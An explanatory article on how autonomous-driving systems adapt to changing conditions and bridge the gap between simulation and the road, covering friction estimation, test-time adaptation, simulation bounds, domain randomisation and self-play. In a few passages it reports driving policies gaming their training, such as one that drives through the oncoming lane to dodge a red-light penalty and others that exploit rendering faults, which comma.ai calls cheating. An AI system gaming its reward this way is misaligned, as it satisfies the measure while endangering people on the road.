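In a simplified example, θ is the friction coefficient and *y* is the car's deceleration. When the tyres are at their limit, deceleration is the friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s², so φ is 9.81. In gentle braking, friction doesn't affect deceleration, so φ is 0. With Γ at 0.0026, each update at the limit closes about a fifth of the gap between the estimated and true coefficients. The example uses the coefficients in *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for vehicle dynamics, which are 0.85 for dry asphalt and 0.70 for wet.

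When the car brakes hard on the dry road, it predicts a deceleration of 8.34 m/s² and measures the same, so the friction estimate stays at 0.85. Rain then lowers the true value to 0.70, but while the car drives gently, φ is 0 and the estimate doesn't change. The next time the car brakes hard, it again predicts 8.34 m/s² but measures 6.87 m/s². The first update lowers the estimate to 0.82, and the second lowers it to about 0.80. At ten updates per second, the estimate reaches about 0.72 after one second.

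That second may come too late. From 110 km/h, the car needs 56 m to stop on the dry road and 68 m on the wet one. If it relied on the old estimate and began to brake 60 m before a stationary queue, it would hit the queue at about 38 km/h, even though its estimate would be almost right by then. The new estimate helps with the next stop. When the road dries, the estimate stays too low until the car brakes hard again. This is safer than an estimate that is too high, but it makes the car drive more slowly than necessary.

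Zhou and colleagues use a more detailed tyre model, in which friction affects the force even below the limit of grip. The model is wrong once the tyres slide, so a monitor checks how much extra force each small increase in slip produces. If the gain is too small, the software pauses learning and gradually lowers the assumed grip. In simulations with friction coefficients between 0.2 and 1.05, the car stayed within 0.05 m/s of its target speed and took 24.4% less time than with a cautious baseline.

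Gradual learning is weakest when friction drops suddenly. *AD-MPCC* (2026) reports that in a simulated race on mixed surfaces, controllers with fixed or only partly adapted models crashed on the first slippery stretch, and only the controller with a fully adapted model finished the lap. *LLA-MPC* (2025) replaces gradual learning with a bank of ready-made models and switches to the one that fits best. After a sudden drop in friction, its simulated car stayed on the track at a higher speed than a car that learned gradually.

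### Learned corrections on real vehicles

Formulas for tyres and suspension leave out some effects, which a learned model can supply. In *SPLIT*, Li, Huang and Li (2026) added a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a correction from similar past measurements and makes almost none where it has no data. They tested it on an electric chassis. In *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Levy, Gibson and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to model the tyre forces on a full-size off-road vehicle. They trained the network on 9.5 hours of driving in California so that it could be adapted by adjusting only a few of its weights. On the vehicle, a Kalman filter made this adjustment five times a second.

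| Real-vehicle test | Speed | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chassis, 579 m track | Up to 15 m/s | 60.12 s per lap | 55.72 s on lap ten |
| Chassis, double lane change | 14 m/s | Hit cones | No contact |
| Chassis, sudden swerve | 10 m/s | Hit cones | No contact |
| Chassis, braking while swerving | 14 to 5 m/s | Skidded and hit cones | No contact |
| Off-road vehicle, three laps | 5.1 and 5.8 m/s on average | 13 crossings of the rollover limit | 3.8 crossings |

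The chassis learned the double lane change from less than ten seconds of data, recorded during the failed attempt. For the two swerving tests, it used less than a minute of data from the race track, so the correction also worked for manoeuvres it had not practised. The chassis tests show that the method can quickly correct an inaccurate model, but they do not show how well it works when the surface changes, because they all took place on uniform dry cement.

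The off-road results are averages of four runs in each configuration. The adapted vehicle drove faster than the unadapted one but spent less time beyond its rollover limit, 0.85 seconds per run compared with 6.64. Its forecasts of its own position were off by 3.1 m, compared with 4.9 m for the unadapted vehicle. The advantage was less consistent in simulation, where the adapted vehicle crossed the limit more often on gentle terrain with many obstacles, 5.3 times per run compared with 3.6.

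Levy and colleagues note that straight driving on flat ground may not provide enough variation to learn from. City driving is often straight and flat, and a robotaxi carrying passengers can hardly swerve to test the road. Controlled trials are also hard to arrange. *Longitudinal-Motion-Aware Lateral Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested changes in tyre stiffness only in simulation because they are difficult to produce systematically on a real car.

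### Adapting perception without labels

Fog and sensor noise change the images that the network receives. Engineers usually retrain a network with labels that mark the objects in each image, but a car in traffic has no such labels. Test-time adaptation replaces them with signals that the car can compute itself.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* uses two signals to adapt the network while driving. The first is the network's uncertainty about the objects it detects. If the network assigns a probability *q* to an object, its uncertainty is the entropy −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0.5. Training lowers this uncertainty by pushing *q* towards 0 or 1. The second signal is the distance between the car's current position and the position the network planned for it one frame earlier. Each training step changes only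 about 0.1% of the network's parameters and takes about 20 milliseconds. The software keeps the change only if it would have improved the earlier plan.

Heavy artificial noise in the camera images raised the collision rate of paths planned by UniAD, an end-to-end network, from 0.29% to 0.95%. Adaptation lowered it to 0.72%. Across six networks, adaptation reversed an average of 30% of the increase in collisions caused by the noise. Both signals were necessary, because when UniAD adapted only to the car's positions, its paths became more accurate but its collision rate rose to 0.99%, higher than without adaptation.

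These results come mostly from recordings of human driving, so the "actual position" was where a competent driver had gone, which is close to a label. In a car that follows its own plans, the comparison would mainly test whether the car carried out its plan, and a bad plan carried out well would pass. In one closed-loop simulation, however, the adapted network avoided a sideswipe that the unadapted one did not.

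Training a network to be more confident can also reinforce its mistakes. If fog makes a shadow look like a pedestrian with a probability of 0.6, this training may raise the probability to 0.9, and the mistake then influences the next update. *DCFS* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how such errors accumulate in image classifiers that learn from their own labels. *CTTA-T* (2025) found the same problem in language models, where the competing methods collapsed on long sequences of difficult tasks. In the driving experiments, one network that adapted without safeguards performed worse for a few frames than it would have with no adaptation, and the extra loss equalled 27.5% of the performance lost to noise. With safeguards, it recovered 25.8% of the performance lost to noise.

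### When old conditions return

The driving experiments also limited errors by restoring the original parameters at the end of each scene. This discards useful learning as well as mistakes, so the car has to adapt from scratch at the next patch of fog. A single friction estimate has the same weakness, since the value for the wet road overwrites the one for the dry road. The Gaussian process on the chassis keeps separate data for different kinds of motion, but not for different road surfaces. Faster learning shortens the time needed to adapt again. *Online Adaptation of Learned Vehicle Dynamics Model with Meta-Learning Approach* (2024) tested a scale-model car on two alternating surfaces and found that a dynamics model trained to adapt quickly did better than a fixed model and one with ordinary updates.

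A car could also store what it has learned for each condition and recognise when that condition returns. *TADIL* (Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds the boundaries between conditions without needing them marked in the data. A pretrained network converts a batch of images into features, and the software compares typical examples with those it has stored for earlier conditions. If they match, it uses the classifier for that condition. Otherwise it stores a new condition and trains a classifier for it.

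They tested it on road images that alternated between day and night in six stages, and it detected every change. Combined with replay, which mixes stored examples into new training, it classified objects in the last night-time stage with 83% accuracy. A system that had no information about the condition reached 58% when retrained only on the daytime stages, and 76% when trained on all six, which is a fairer comparison.

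Day and night are easy to tell apart in a picture, but a dry road and an icy one may not be. The method finds the boundaries between conditions without labels, but it needs labelled images to train each new classifier. A car could use it to switch to a model already trained for night driving, but a condition new to the whole fleet would still require labelled data and an offline update.

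## Why a policy trained in simulation behaves differently on the road

Most reinforcement learning for driving takes place in simulation, so the policy learns what works in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the sim-to-real gap can mislead engineers. If the simulator is more forgiving than the road, engineers miss failures and gain false confidence. If it is less forgiving, they waste time on failures that never happen on the road. Of the 235 studies reviewed, 84 dealt only with perception, 21 only with the vehicle's physical response and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users.

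### Sensor images and vehicle response

A simulated camera image differs from a real one in texture, lighting and noise, and a network trained on one kind may misread the other. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated this problem from errors in the simulator's model of the vehicle. They drove a model car around indoor tracks and built a digital copy of the car and the tracks. They tested an end-to-end network trained on real camera images and a modular system that located obstacles with a depth sensor. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

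| Test | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car and sensors, virtual obstacles | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, same course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the first course, the end-to-end network left the track whenever its images were simulated, even on the real car, so the images caused the failures. The network had learned from real images and was unfamiliar with simulated ones. A policy trained in simulation has the opposite problem, because it is unfamiliar with real images. The modular system had failures in reality that did not appear in simulation. With the exact positions of the obstacles, its planner completed all eight runs in simulation and all eight in reality, so the system's real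 failures also came from perception.

The simulator also modelled the vehicle's motion poorly. Given the same commands as the real car, the simulated car travelled 30% farther and turned left on a 45% smaller radius. These errors mattered little at the model car's speed of about 0.6 m/s, but they would matter more on a road.

Real steering and brakes also respond with a delay, which simple simulators leave out. In *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (2026), a wheeled robot learned to reach a target position in a simulator where it obeyed every command instantly. It succeeded in up to 100% of attempts there, but in a more realistic simulator it succeeded in 45% when it had to get within 15 cm of the target and 25% when it had to get within 10 cm. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that, on a real racing vehicle,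 a policy trained without a model of the actuators steered late and was clearly slower than one trained with it. The simulator in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) therefore includes a delayed steering response, as well as wind.

Computing and communication add further delay. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which a real robot's success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.29 when training in simulation did not vary the delay.

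### Other road users and the mix of situations

The same planner can score differently depending on how the simulator controls other vehicles. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, which learned from human driving, scored 90 out of 100 on nuPlan when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and 83 when they followed a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. When *nuPlan-R* replaced this formula with learned agents, two planners swapped ranks on hard scenarios.

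| Planner | Traffic that follows the formula | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 |

Each planner may score higher in the kind of traffic that resembles it, since PDM-Closed itself extends the formula. The scoring may also explain part of the change. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), some of nuPlan's measures reward a planner for staying close to the human driver's recorded path, which becomes harder to follow as traffic reacts more. All these results compare one simulator with another, so they do not show which planner would drive better on a road. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) adds that local driving habits can change how vehicles interact, and that simulators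 reproduce rare events only partly.

A simulator could copy every scene perfectly and still give the wrong failure rate if it contained the scenes in the wrong proportions. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of ordinary scenes and 20% of scenes with roadworks. If roadworks scenes make up 1% of the simulation, the policy fails in 1.19% of all simulated scenes. In a city where roadworks scenes make up 10% of the total, it fails in 2.9%.

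### How small errors combine

Suppose a car travelling at 36 km/h must move at least 1.5 m sideways within 20 m to clear a parked lorry, and the policy's target is 2 m. A car on a path of constant curvature κ moves sideways by about κ*x*²/2 over a distance *x*, so the policy commands a curvature of 0.01 per metre.

| Error | Sideways movement | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | 0.50 m |
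| Camera places the lorry 0.2 m too far to the side | 1.80 m | 0.30 m |
| Car turns 10% less than commanded | 1.80 m | 0.30 m |
| Steering starts 0.1 s late | 1.81 m | 0.31 m |
| All three | 1.46 m | Collision |

Each error alone leaves about 0.3 m of clearance. Together they cause a collision, because the wrong image makes the policy command too little steering, and the real car then responds late and steers even less than commanded.

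A policy can often correct such errors at the next step. But if there is a delay, each correction responds to an outdated position, so the car may start to swing from side to side. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that errors that look acceptable on their own can together make a racing car unstable, and that the rare longest delays often matter more than the average delay. They also describe policies that rank first in simulation but do worse than others on real hardware, typically because the policies learned to exploit flaws in the simulator, such as unrealistically smooth dynamics. Ordinary cars have more room for error than racing cars, which drive close to the limit of grip.

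### A bound on the difference

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how much an inaccurate simulator can distort a policy's value. Let *P* be the transition probabilities on the road and *P̂* those in the simulator. The lemma assumes that, for every state and action, the total variation distance between them (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event) is at most ε. It also assumes that the reward is the same on the road and in the simulator, depends only on the state and action, and lies between 0 and *R*.

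Let *V*(*s*) be the expected total reward on the road when a fixed policy starts in state *s*, and *V̂*(*s*) the same in the simulator. Neither can exceed *R* + γ*R* + γ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − γ). The immediate reward is the same, so the two values differ only through the next state:

*V*(*s*) − *V̂*(*s*) = γ(E_P[*V*] − E_P̂[*V*]) + γE_P̂[*V* − *V̂*].

Here E_P and E_P̂ are averages over the next state on the road and in the simulator. The bracket averages the same values over two distributions that differ by at most ε, so it is at most ε*R*/(1 − γ). The last average is at most Δ, the largest difference between *V* and *V̂* in any state. Therefore Δ ≤ γε*R*/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives

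Δ ≤ γε*R*/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error in one transition can change all later rewards, and the other appears because an error can occur at every step.

If γ is 0.98 and ε is 0.001, the values differ by at most 2.45*R*, compared with a highest possible value of 50*R*. If ε is 0.05, the bound is 122.5*R*, which is useless because it exceeds any possible difference. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the bound gets too large because the misplaced probability counted in its derivation can exceed 1. They prove a tighter bound, γε*R*/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)], which gives 2.34*R* and 35.5*R* in these two cases. They also show that the best policy for the simulator can fall short of the best policy for the road by up to twice the bound.

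For a drive of fixed length, the same reasoning limits the difference between two failure probabilities. Imagine a real and a simulated car with the same policy and the same starting state. It is possible to pair their random outcomes so that, at each step, they stay together with a probability of at least 1 − ε. After *H* steps they are still together with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*H*, and only cars that have separated can have different outcomes. The failure probabilities therefore differ by at most

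1 − (1 − ε)^*H*.

A 20-second drive at ten steps a second has 200 steps. With ε at 0.001, the limit is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.181, or about 18 percentage points. A policy that never fails in simulation could therefore fail in up to about 18% of such drives on the road.

Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that their bound cannot be improved. The equivalent in driving is a simulated car that never crashes and a real car that has a 0.001 chance of crashing at every step. Usually the simulator is wrong only in some states, not all of its errors lead to crashes, and the car can recover from many of them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a version of the bound that weights each error by how often it occurs when the policy runs under the true dynamics. If the simulator is wrong only on wet bends, and the car spends at most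 10 of the 200 steps on them, the bound falls to 1 percentage point.

The bound also depends on conditions that a driving simulator rarely meets. Total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the simulator always puts the car at 10.00 m and the real car always reaches 10.01 m, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound allows any result. A small ε is hard to verify. Engineers would need about 3,000 trials of the real car from the same state, without seeing a given outcome that the simulator lacks, to rule out a 0.001 chance of that outcome with 95% confidence.

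The derivation also assumes that the policy receives the true state. Sensor errors that are independent from one step to the next can count as part of the transition probabilities, because they change the action and so the next state. Errors from a dirty lens persist, so they can be counted this way only if the state includes the dirt. The derivation also requires the same mix of starting situations in simulation and on the road. If the two mixes differ by a total variation distance of 0.1, the limit in the 20-second example rises from 18 to 26 percentage points.

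### Sim2Real-AD within the simulator

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) transferred a policy from CARLA to a full-size electric van without training it on any real driving. The policy was trained with reinforcement learning, and a vision-language model helped rate its driving only during training. The policy's main input was a perfect top-down map of its surroundings from the simulator, and it output steering and throttle commands for the simulated car.

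On the van, software builds the map from a single front camera. An existing network labels each pixel as road, vehicle and so on, and a geometric formula that treats the ground as flat projects the labels onto it. The policy now outputs a path curvature κ and a target speed. The van's controller turns the front wheels by arctan(*L*κ), where *L* is the distance between the axles. In a bend with a 20 m radius, the wheels turn 8.2° on the simulated car and 10.4° on the longer van, but the policy outputs the same curvature for both. The policy trained for a million steps with the new outputs and the perfect map, then for 500,000 with maps derived from simulated camera images.

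Huang and colleagues tested each stage in CARLA on ten new routes in the training town.

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect map, direct commands | 0.57 | 0.20 | 187 m |
| Perfect map, curvature and speed | 0.37 | 0.30 | 118 m |
| Camera-derived map, curvature and speed | 0.27 | 0.30 | 100 m |
| Direct transfer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 84 m |

In direct transfer, the original policy received the camera-derived map without any adaptation. The full method did better than direct transfer by about two drives in 30, a difference that could easily be chance, and it had more collisions. Both adapted versions came from a single training run, so another run might give different figures.

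The new outputs reduced the success rate more than the camera-derived map did, even though the map was very inaccurate. The area that both the camera-derived and true maps marked as road was 35% of the area that either marked as road. For lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, the equivalent figure was below 1%. Of the full method's 22 failures in 30 drives, 13 were red-light violations and 9 were collisions.

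In four other CARLA towns, neither the original nor the adapted policy succeeded in more than 10% of drives. The original policy still had its perfect map and simulated car, so the unfamiliar streets and traffic were enough to make it fail.

### The van trials

On 23 December 2025, the van drove three scenarios in Madison, Wisconsin, 20 times each. The first policy succeeded in 18 trials of following another vehicle, 16 of passing a stationary obstacle and 15 of dealing with a stop sign, where a pedestrian might be near the crossing. A second policy, trained with a simpler reward, succeeded in 14, 5 and 2 trials, respectively. At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 4 trials with the first policy and 16 with the second.

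The first policy had different tasks on the road and in CARLA, so its higher success rates on the road (75% to 90%, compared with 27% in CARLA and 57% with perfect inputs) do not show that the gap was closed. The CARLA routes had traffic lights and 80 other road users, including motorcycles that often cut in. The van drove short, isolated scenes on straight or gently curved roads, along a route recorded beforehand, at no more than 15 km/h. From that speed a vehicle can stop on dry asphalt in about 1.1 m, compared with 6 m from 35 km/h, the policy's top speed in CARLA. Measuring the gap would require running the same three scenarios in CARLA under the same limits.

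The trials also provide little evidence about other days or places. Fifteen successes in 20 independent trials are compatible with a true rate between about 53% and 89%, and these trials shared one site and one day's weather. Huang and colleagues call the trials a proof of concept.

It is also unclear how much of the safe driving came from the policy. A separate safety layer capped the speed, limited the steering and could brake in an emergency. When Huang and colleagues replayed recordings from the stop-sign scenario to the policy, its target speed averaged 32.4 km/h in clear frames and 30.0 km/h in frames with a detected hazard. Both speeds are about twice the cap, so the reduction alone would not have slowed the van. Replay is only a rough guide to live driving, and in the live trial described in the paper, the van braked smoothly before the crossing. But the paper reports no trials without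 the safety layer. The comparison between the two policies is more informative because both drove with the same layer.

### The transfer bound and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues also offer what they call a transfer guarantee. If *J* is the expected total discounted reward, it states that

*J*_road ≥ *J*_sim − *L*ᵣ*L*_π*e*/(1 − γ) − *L*ᵣ*v*²*T*²*c*/[2(1 − γ)] − 2*R*δ/(1 − γ)².

The first loss comes from *e*, the average error in the camera-derived map. The second comes from *c*, the largest error in the path's curvature, at top speed *v* over a time *T*. The third comes from δ, the total variation distance between the camera-derived maps in training and those on the road. *R* is the largest absolute value of the reward. *L*_π limits how much a small change in the map can change the policy's action, and *L*ᵣ limits how much a small change in the vehicle's state can change the reward.

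A collision penalty violates the assumption about *L*ᵣ, because the reward jumps when the gap to another car shrinks from a millimetre to zero. The first term also leaves out compounding, because the proof includes only each wrong action's effect on the reward at that step. The action also moves the car, which changes its later observations and rewards.

The third term rests on a faulty step, so the formula is not a guarantee as it stands. The proof should use the largest difference between training and road maps in any single state, but it uses the difference between all training maps and all road maps taken together. Suppose half of all traffic lights are red and half are green, and on the road the camera software reads every red light as green and every green one as red. The overall mix of maps stays the same, so δ is zero and the formula predicts no loss from this term, although the policy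 gets every light wrong.

Even a corrected version of the formula would probably give little information about the van. Huang and colleagues measured none of the three errors on the road. With γ at 0.98, as in their training, the third term is 5,000*R*δ. The total reward cannot differ by more than 100*R*, so this term is uninformative once δ exceeds 0.02, and maps with more than 500,000 cells can easily differ by more than that. The formula also has no term for how other road users behave or for unfamiliar streets, which were enough to make the policy fail in the other CARLA towns.

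## Training methods that narrow the gap between simulation and the road

Engineers can narrow the sim-to-real gap by making the simulator more accurate or by training a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors. Most projects combine several methods because each one addresses only part of the gap.

### System identification

System identification fits a simulator to a particular vehicle. Engineers record the commands sent to the vehicle and the motion that follows. They then adjust the simulator's parameters, θ, until the same commands produce nearly the same motion, by minimising

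Σ ‖*x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ(θ)‖²,

where *x*ₜ is the recorded state at time *t* and *x̂*ₜ(θ) is the simulated one.

For *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, an expert drove a 1/8-scale car for 36 minutes with as many different amounts of tyre slip as possible. The researchers compared sequences of 0.85 seconds rather than single steps, so errors that build up over time counted heavily. They also fitted the steering delay. If the policy commands an angle δ* and the wheels are at δ, the angle changes at the rate (δ* − δ)/*T*, so the wheels cover 63% of the difference in time *T*.

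A policy trained only in this simulator averaged 5.77 seconds a lap on the real car, compared with 5.94 for an expert human driver. A policy trained without the actuator delays took 6.79 seconds. But the car raced on the same 17 m track as in training, and a motion-capture system measured its position, so the policy did not rely on camera images.

The fit holds only for the vehicle and conditions in the recording, so rain or new tyres make it outdated. Some parameters also differ from car to car. Comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to many existing car models. According to *openpilot 0.10*, the 2025 release notes, the software estimates each car's steering delay during driving. The previous version computed the estimate but did not use it, so that the company could check the values first.

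### Domain randomisation

Some error always remains, so engineers also train the policy in many slightly different simulators. At the start of each training run, the software draws the simulator's parameters ξ, such as friction, mass and steering delay, from a distribution *p*(ξ) that the engineers have chosen. Training then seeks the policy π with the highest average return over all of them:

*J*(π) = E_ξ[ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, ξ] ].

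The inner average covers everything that can happen in one version of the simulator, and the outer average covers the versions.

Suppose a car approaches a bend with a radius *R* of 50 m and must choose its speed *v* without any information about the friction coefficient *μ*. It stays on the road if *v*² ≤ *μgR*. Its reward is its speed in metres per second if it gets round the bend, and −100 if it slides off. If every friction value in the training range is equally likely, the best policy in this example is to drive at the highest speed that is safe at the lowest friction value.

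| Friction in training | Speed chosen | Dry road (limit 71 km/h) | Packed snow (limit 36 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 67 km/h | Gets round | Slides off |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 25 km/h | Gets round, at a third of the possible speed | Gets round |

Training on the narrow range produces a brittle policy, while training on the wide range produces an overcautious one. A policy that receives a friction estimate, or uses a record of how the car has responded so far, could drive at a suitable speed on both surfaces.

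A policy can still fail in conditions that its training range includes. If 99% of training runs have a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 1% have 0.2, driving at the dry-road limit earns an average reward of 18.6, while driving at the snow limit earns 9.9. The policy with the highest average reward would slide off every snowy bend. It would slow down only if the penalty for sliding off exceeded about 970.

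The results from the 1/8-scale car mostly matched the example. As the researchers varied friction more widely in training, the car's laps became slower but it strayed less from the track. Varying all the vehicle's parameters gave slower laps and more straying than varying friction alone. The policy had no memory, so it could not infer the parameters of the car it was driving. The researchers settled on a friction spread of only 2%, which covers dust and small temperature changes but not the drop of about 75% from dry asphalt to packed snow. They concluded that randomisation cannot fully make up for an inaccurate vehicle model.

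A middle range also worked best in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), where the error in a humanoid robot's forward speed was 0.35 m/s with a narrow range, 0.20 m/s with a middle range and 0.27 m/s with a wide range.

Engineers cannot reliably choose the range of randomisation from simulated results. In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025), a policy trained without random disturbances succeeded in 80% of simulated trials, and one trained with them succeeded in 75%. Only the policy trained with the full set of randomisations worked on the real vehicle.

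### Self-play

Training can also vary how other drivers behave. In self-play, copies of the same policy drive many or all of the vehicles in a scene, each with its own destination. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, without recordings of human driving, and the traffic changes as the policy improves.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used this method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they plan to run a real vehicle. They gave each simulated driver different reward weights, so that some put avoiding collisions above everything else and others largely ignored them. They also multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA, because they steered too much or too little. Friction varied between 0.7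 and 1.3, which does not cover driving on snow.

On one set of CARLA routes, the two policies trained by Sisask and colleagues scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. The scores are not directly comparable, because Gigaflow had a network about ten times larger and had trained on CARLA's own maps. Sisask and colleagues also inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 84% to CARLA's different definition of a violation. In the other 16%, the car exploited a loophole in the reward by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. Training had penalised crossing the line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Varying the friction or the traffic would not remove this loophole.

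Cars that train only with copies of themselves may also develop habits that people do not expect. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to real-world use. A small amount of human driving data can help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports the share of test drives in which the policy was at fault for a collision, in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

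| Maps used in self-play | No human data | 30 minutes of human data | 3 hours of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | – | – |

Adding maps helped far more than adding human data, and three hours of human driving helped less than 30 minutes did. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) applies the same idea to new cities, using self-play on a city's map to adapt a policy before anyone has recorded driving there.

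There is much less evidence from real roads. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained a self-play policy that ranked first on two planning benchmarks, but both are simulations. *DriveZero* (2026), a report by the carmaker Xiaomi, states that the company uses self-play for its real-world deployment because replayed and rule-based traffic does not respond as real drivers do. The benefit on the nuPlan benchmark was small. Xiaomi says this is because nuPlan's own traffic follows a formula, so the benchmark does not reward more natural interaction.

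### From simplified scenes to camera images

Fast self-play simulators usually supply the positions of objects, while an end-to-end network takes images as input. An image translation network can redraw simulated images in the style of a real camera. The driving policy then trains on the redrawn images with the simulator's original labels. This fails if the translation removes a pedestrian or adds a car, because the labels no longer match the image.

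Some newer systems leave the simulated images crude and adapt the policy's perception instead. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built Gigapixel, a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes and produces 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU. They first trained a teacher network by self-play, giving it exact object positions. A student network then controlled all the cars using only the simple images and learned to copy the path the teacher would have taken from each situation. Finally, they retrained the student's perception, but not its planning, on pairs of real and simulated images of the same scene, so that both images produced similar internal features.

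They tested the resulting planner in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings, and compared it with DrivoR, a similar planner that learned from human driving. Higher scores are better.

| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, human driving | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| DrivoR, with added simulated scenes | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
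| Gigapixel, self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

Self-play performed best on average but worst on the extreme scenarios, where its training on near-collisions might have been expected to help most.

The perception step may be part of the reason. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach. Its planner drove 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, and the researchers then trained a vision network on 1.83 million real frames to supply the planner's input features. The frames came from nuPlan's recordings, which contain few near-collisions. A planner may therefore have learned how to escape dangerous situations but depend on a vision network trained on very few of them.

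### Mixing simulated and real data

Engineers can also train one network on real and simulated scenes together. Xiaomi's camera-based planner learned from about 100,000 real scenes by copying paths from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes raised its score on a difficult version of NAVSIM from 51.5 to 57.1. Its score rose from 60.8 to 69.1 on scenes that start from a disturbed position, but fell from 84.1 to 82.3 on the original recorded scenes. The disturbed scenes use artificially rendered images, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with rendering rather than better driving. On HUGSIM, adding simulated scenes helped DrivoR on medium scenarios and hurt it on the others.

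On NAVSIM's standard test, Xiaomi's planner scored 95.3 and the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. The planner's higher progress score (92.5, against 87.5 for the humans) outweighed its lower collision-avoidance score (99.2, against 100). Its higher total is therefore not evidence of safer driving.

Training can also introduce real data in stages. Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, started in pure simulation, then replaced parts of it with real hardware and a real vehicle, and finished on a proving ground. The resulting controller safely steered an electric car along a given path from the first deployment, but this is a much narrower task than driving in traffic.

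### Reconstructing recorded scenes

A simulator can also start from a real recording and calculate what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. In reprojection, software estimates the distance of every pixel, moves the resulting 3D points to match the new position, and fills the gaps. Comma.ai trained its released models this way for several years. 3D Gaussian splatting, which HUGSIM uses, instead represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs fitted to the recorded images.

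The images look real because they come from a real street, but they get worse as the car moves away from the recorded route. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* reports that comma.ai's reprojection treated the scene as static, so a neighbouring driver did not react if the car swerved. It also rendered reflections and night lighting incorrectly, and the company usually kept the simulated car within 4 m of its recorded position. Reconstruction also cannot show a street that the recording car never entered. NVIDIA gives the example of turning right at a junction where the recording car went straight.

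Policies can exploit the visual faults. If the image is distorted in a particular way whenever the car is too far left, the policy can learn to steer right when it detects the distortion, without using the road's position in the image. Comma.ai calls this cheating. Real cameras don't produce this distortion, so the policy doesn't make the correction on the road.

### comma.ai's learned simulator

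Comma.ai therefore replaced reprojection with a world model, which generates each new image from earlier images and the car's movement. The same model supplies the corrections that the policy learns from.

Training starts from a recording of a human driver. The world model receives two seconds of past images and one second of images from later in the recording, while the policy receives only the past images. The policy chooses an action, random noise disturbs the result, and the world model generates the next image from the car's new position. The world model also outputs the action that would bring the car back to the human driver's later position. Training adjusts the policy towards that action, and the updated policy drives the next simulations.

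A world model trained only on normal driving has few examples of recovery, like a policy that imitates good drivers. The later images, which comma.ai calls future anchoring, make up for this by showing where the car should end up. If the car is half a metre too far left, the world model can use them to plan a way back. In traffic, the policy doesn't need later images because it has learned to make the correction from past images alone.

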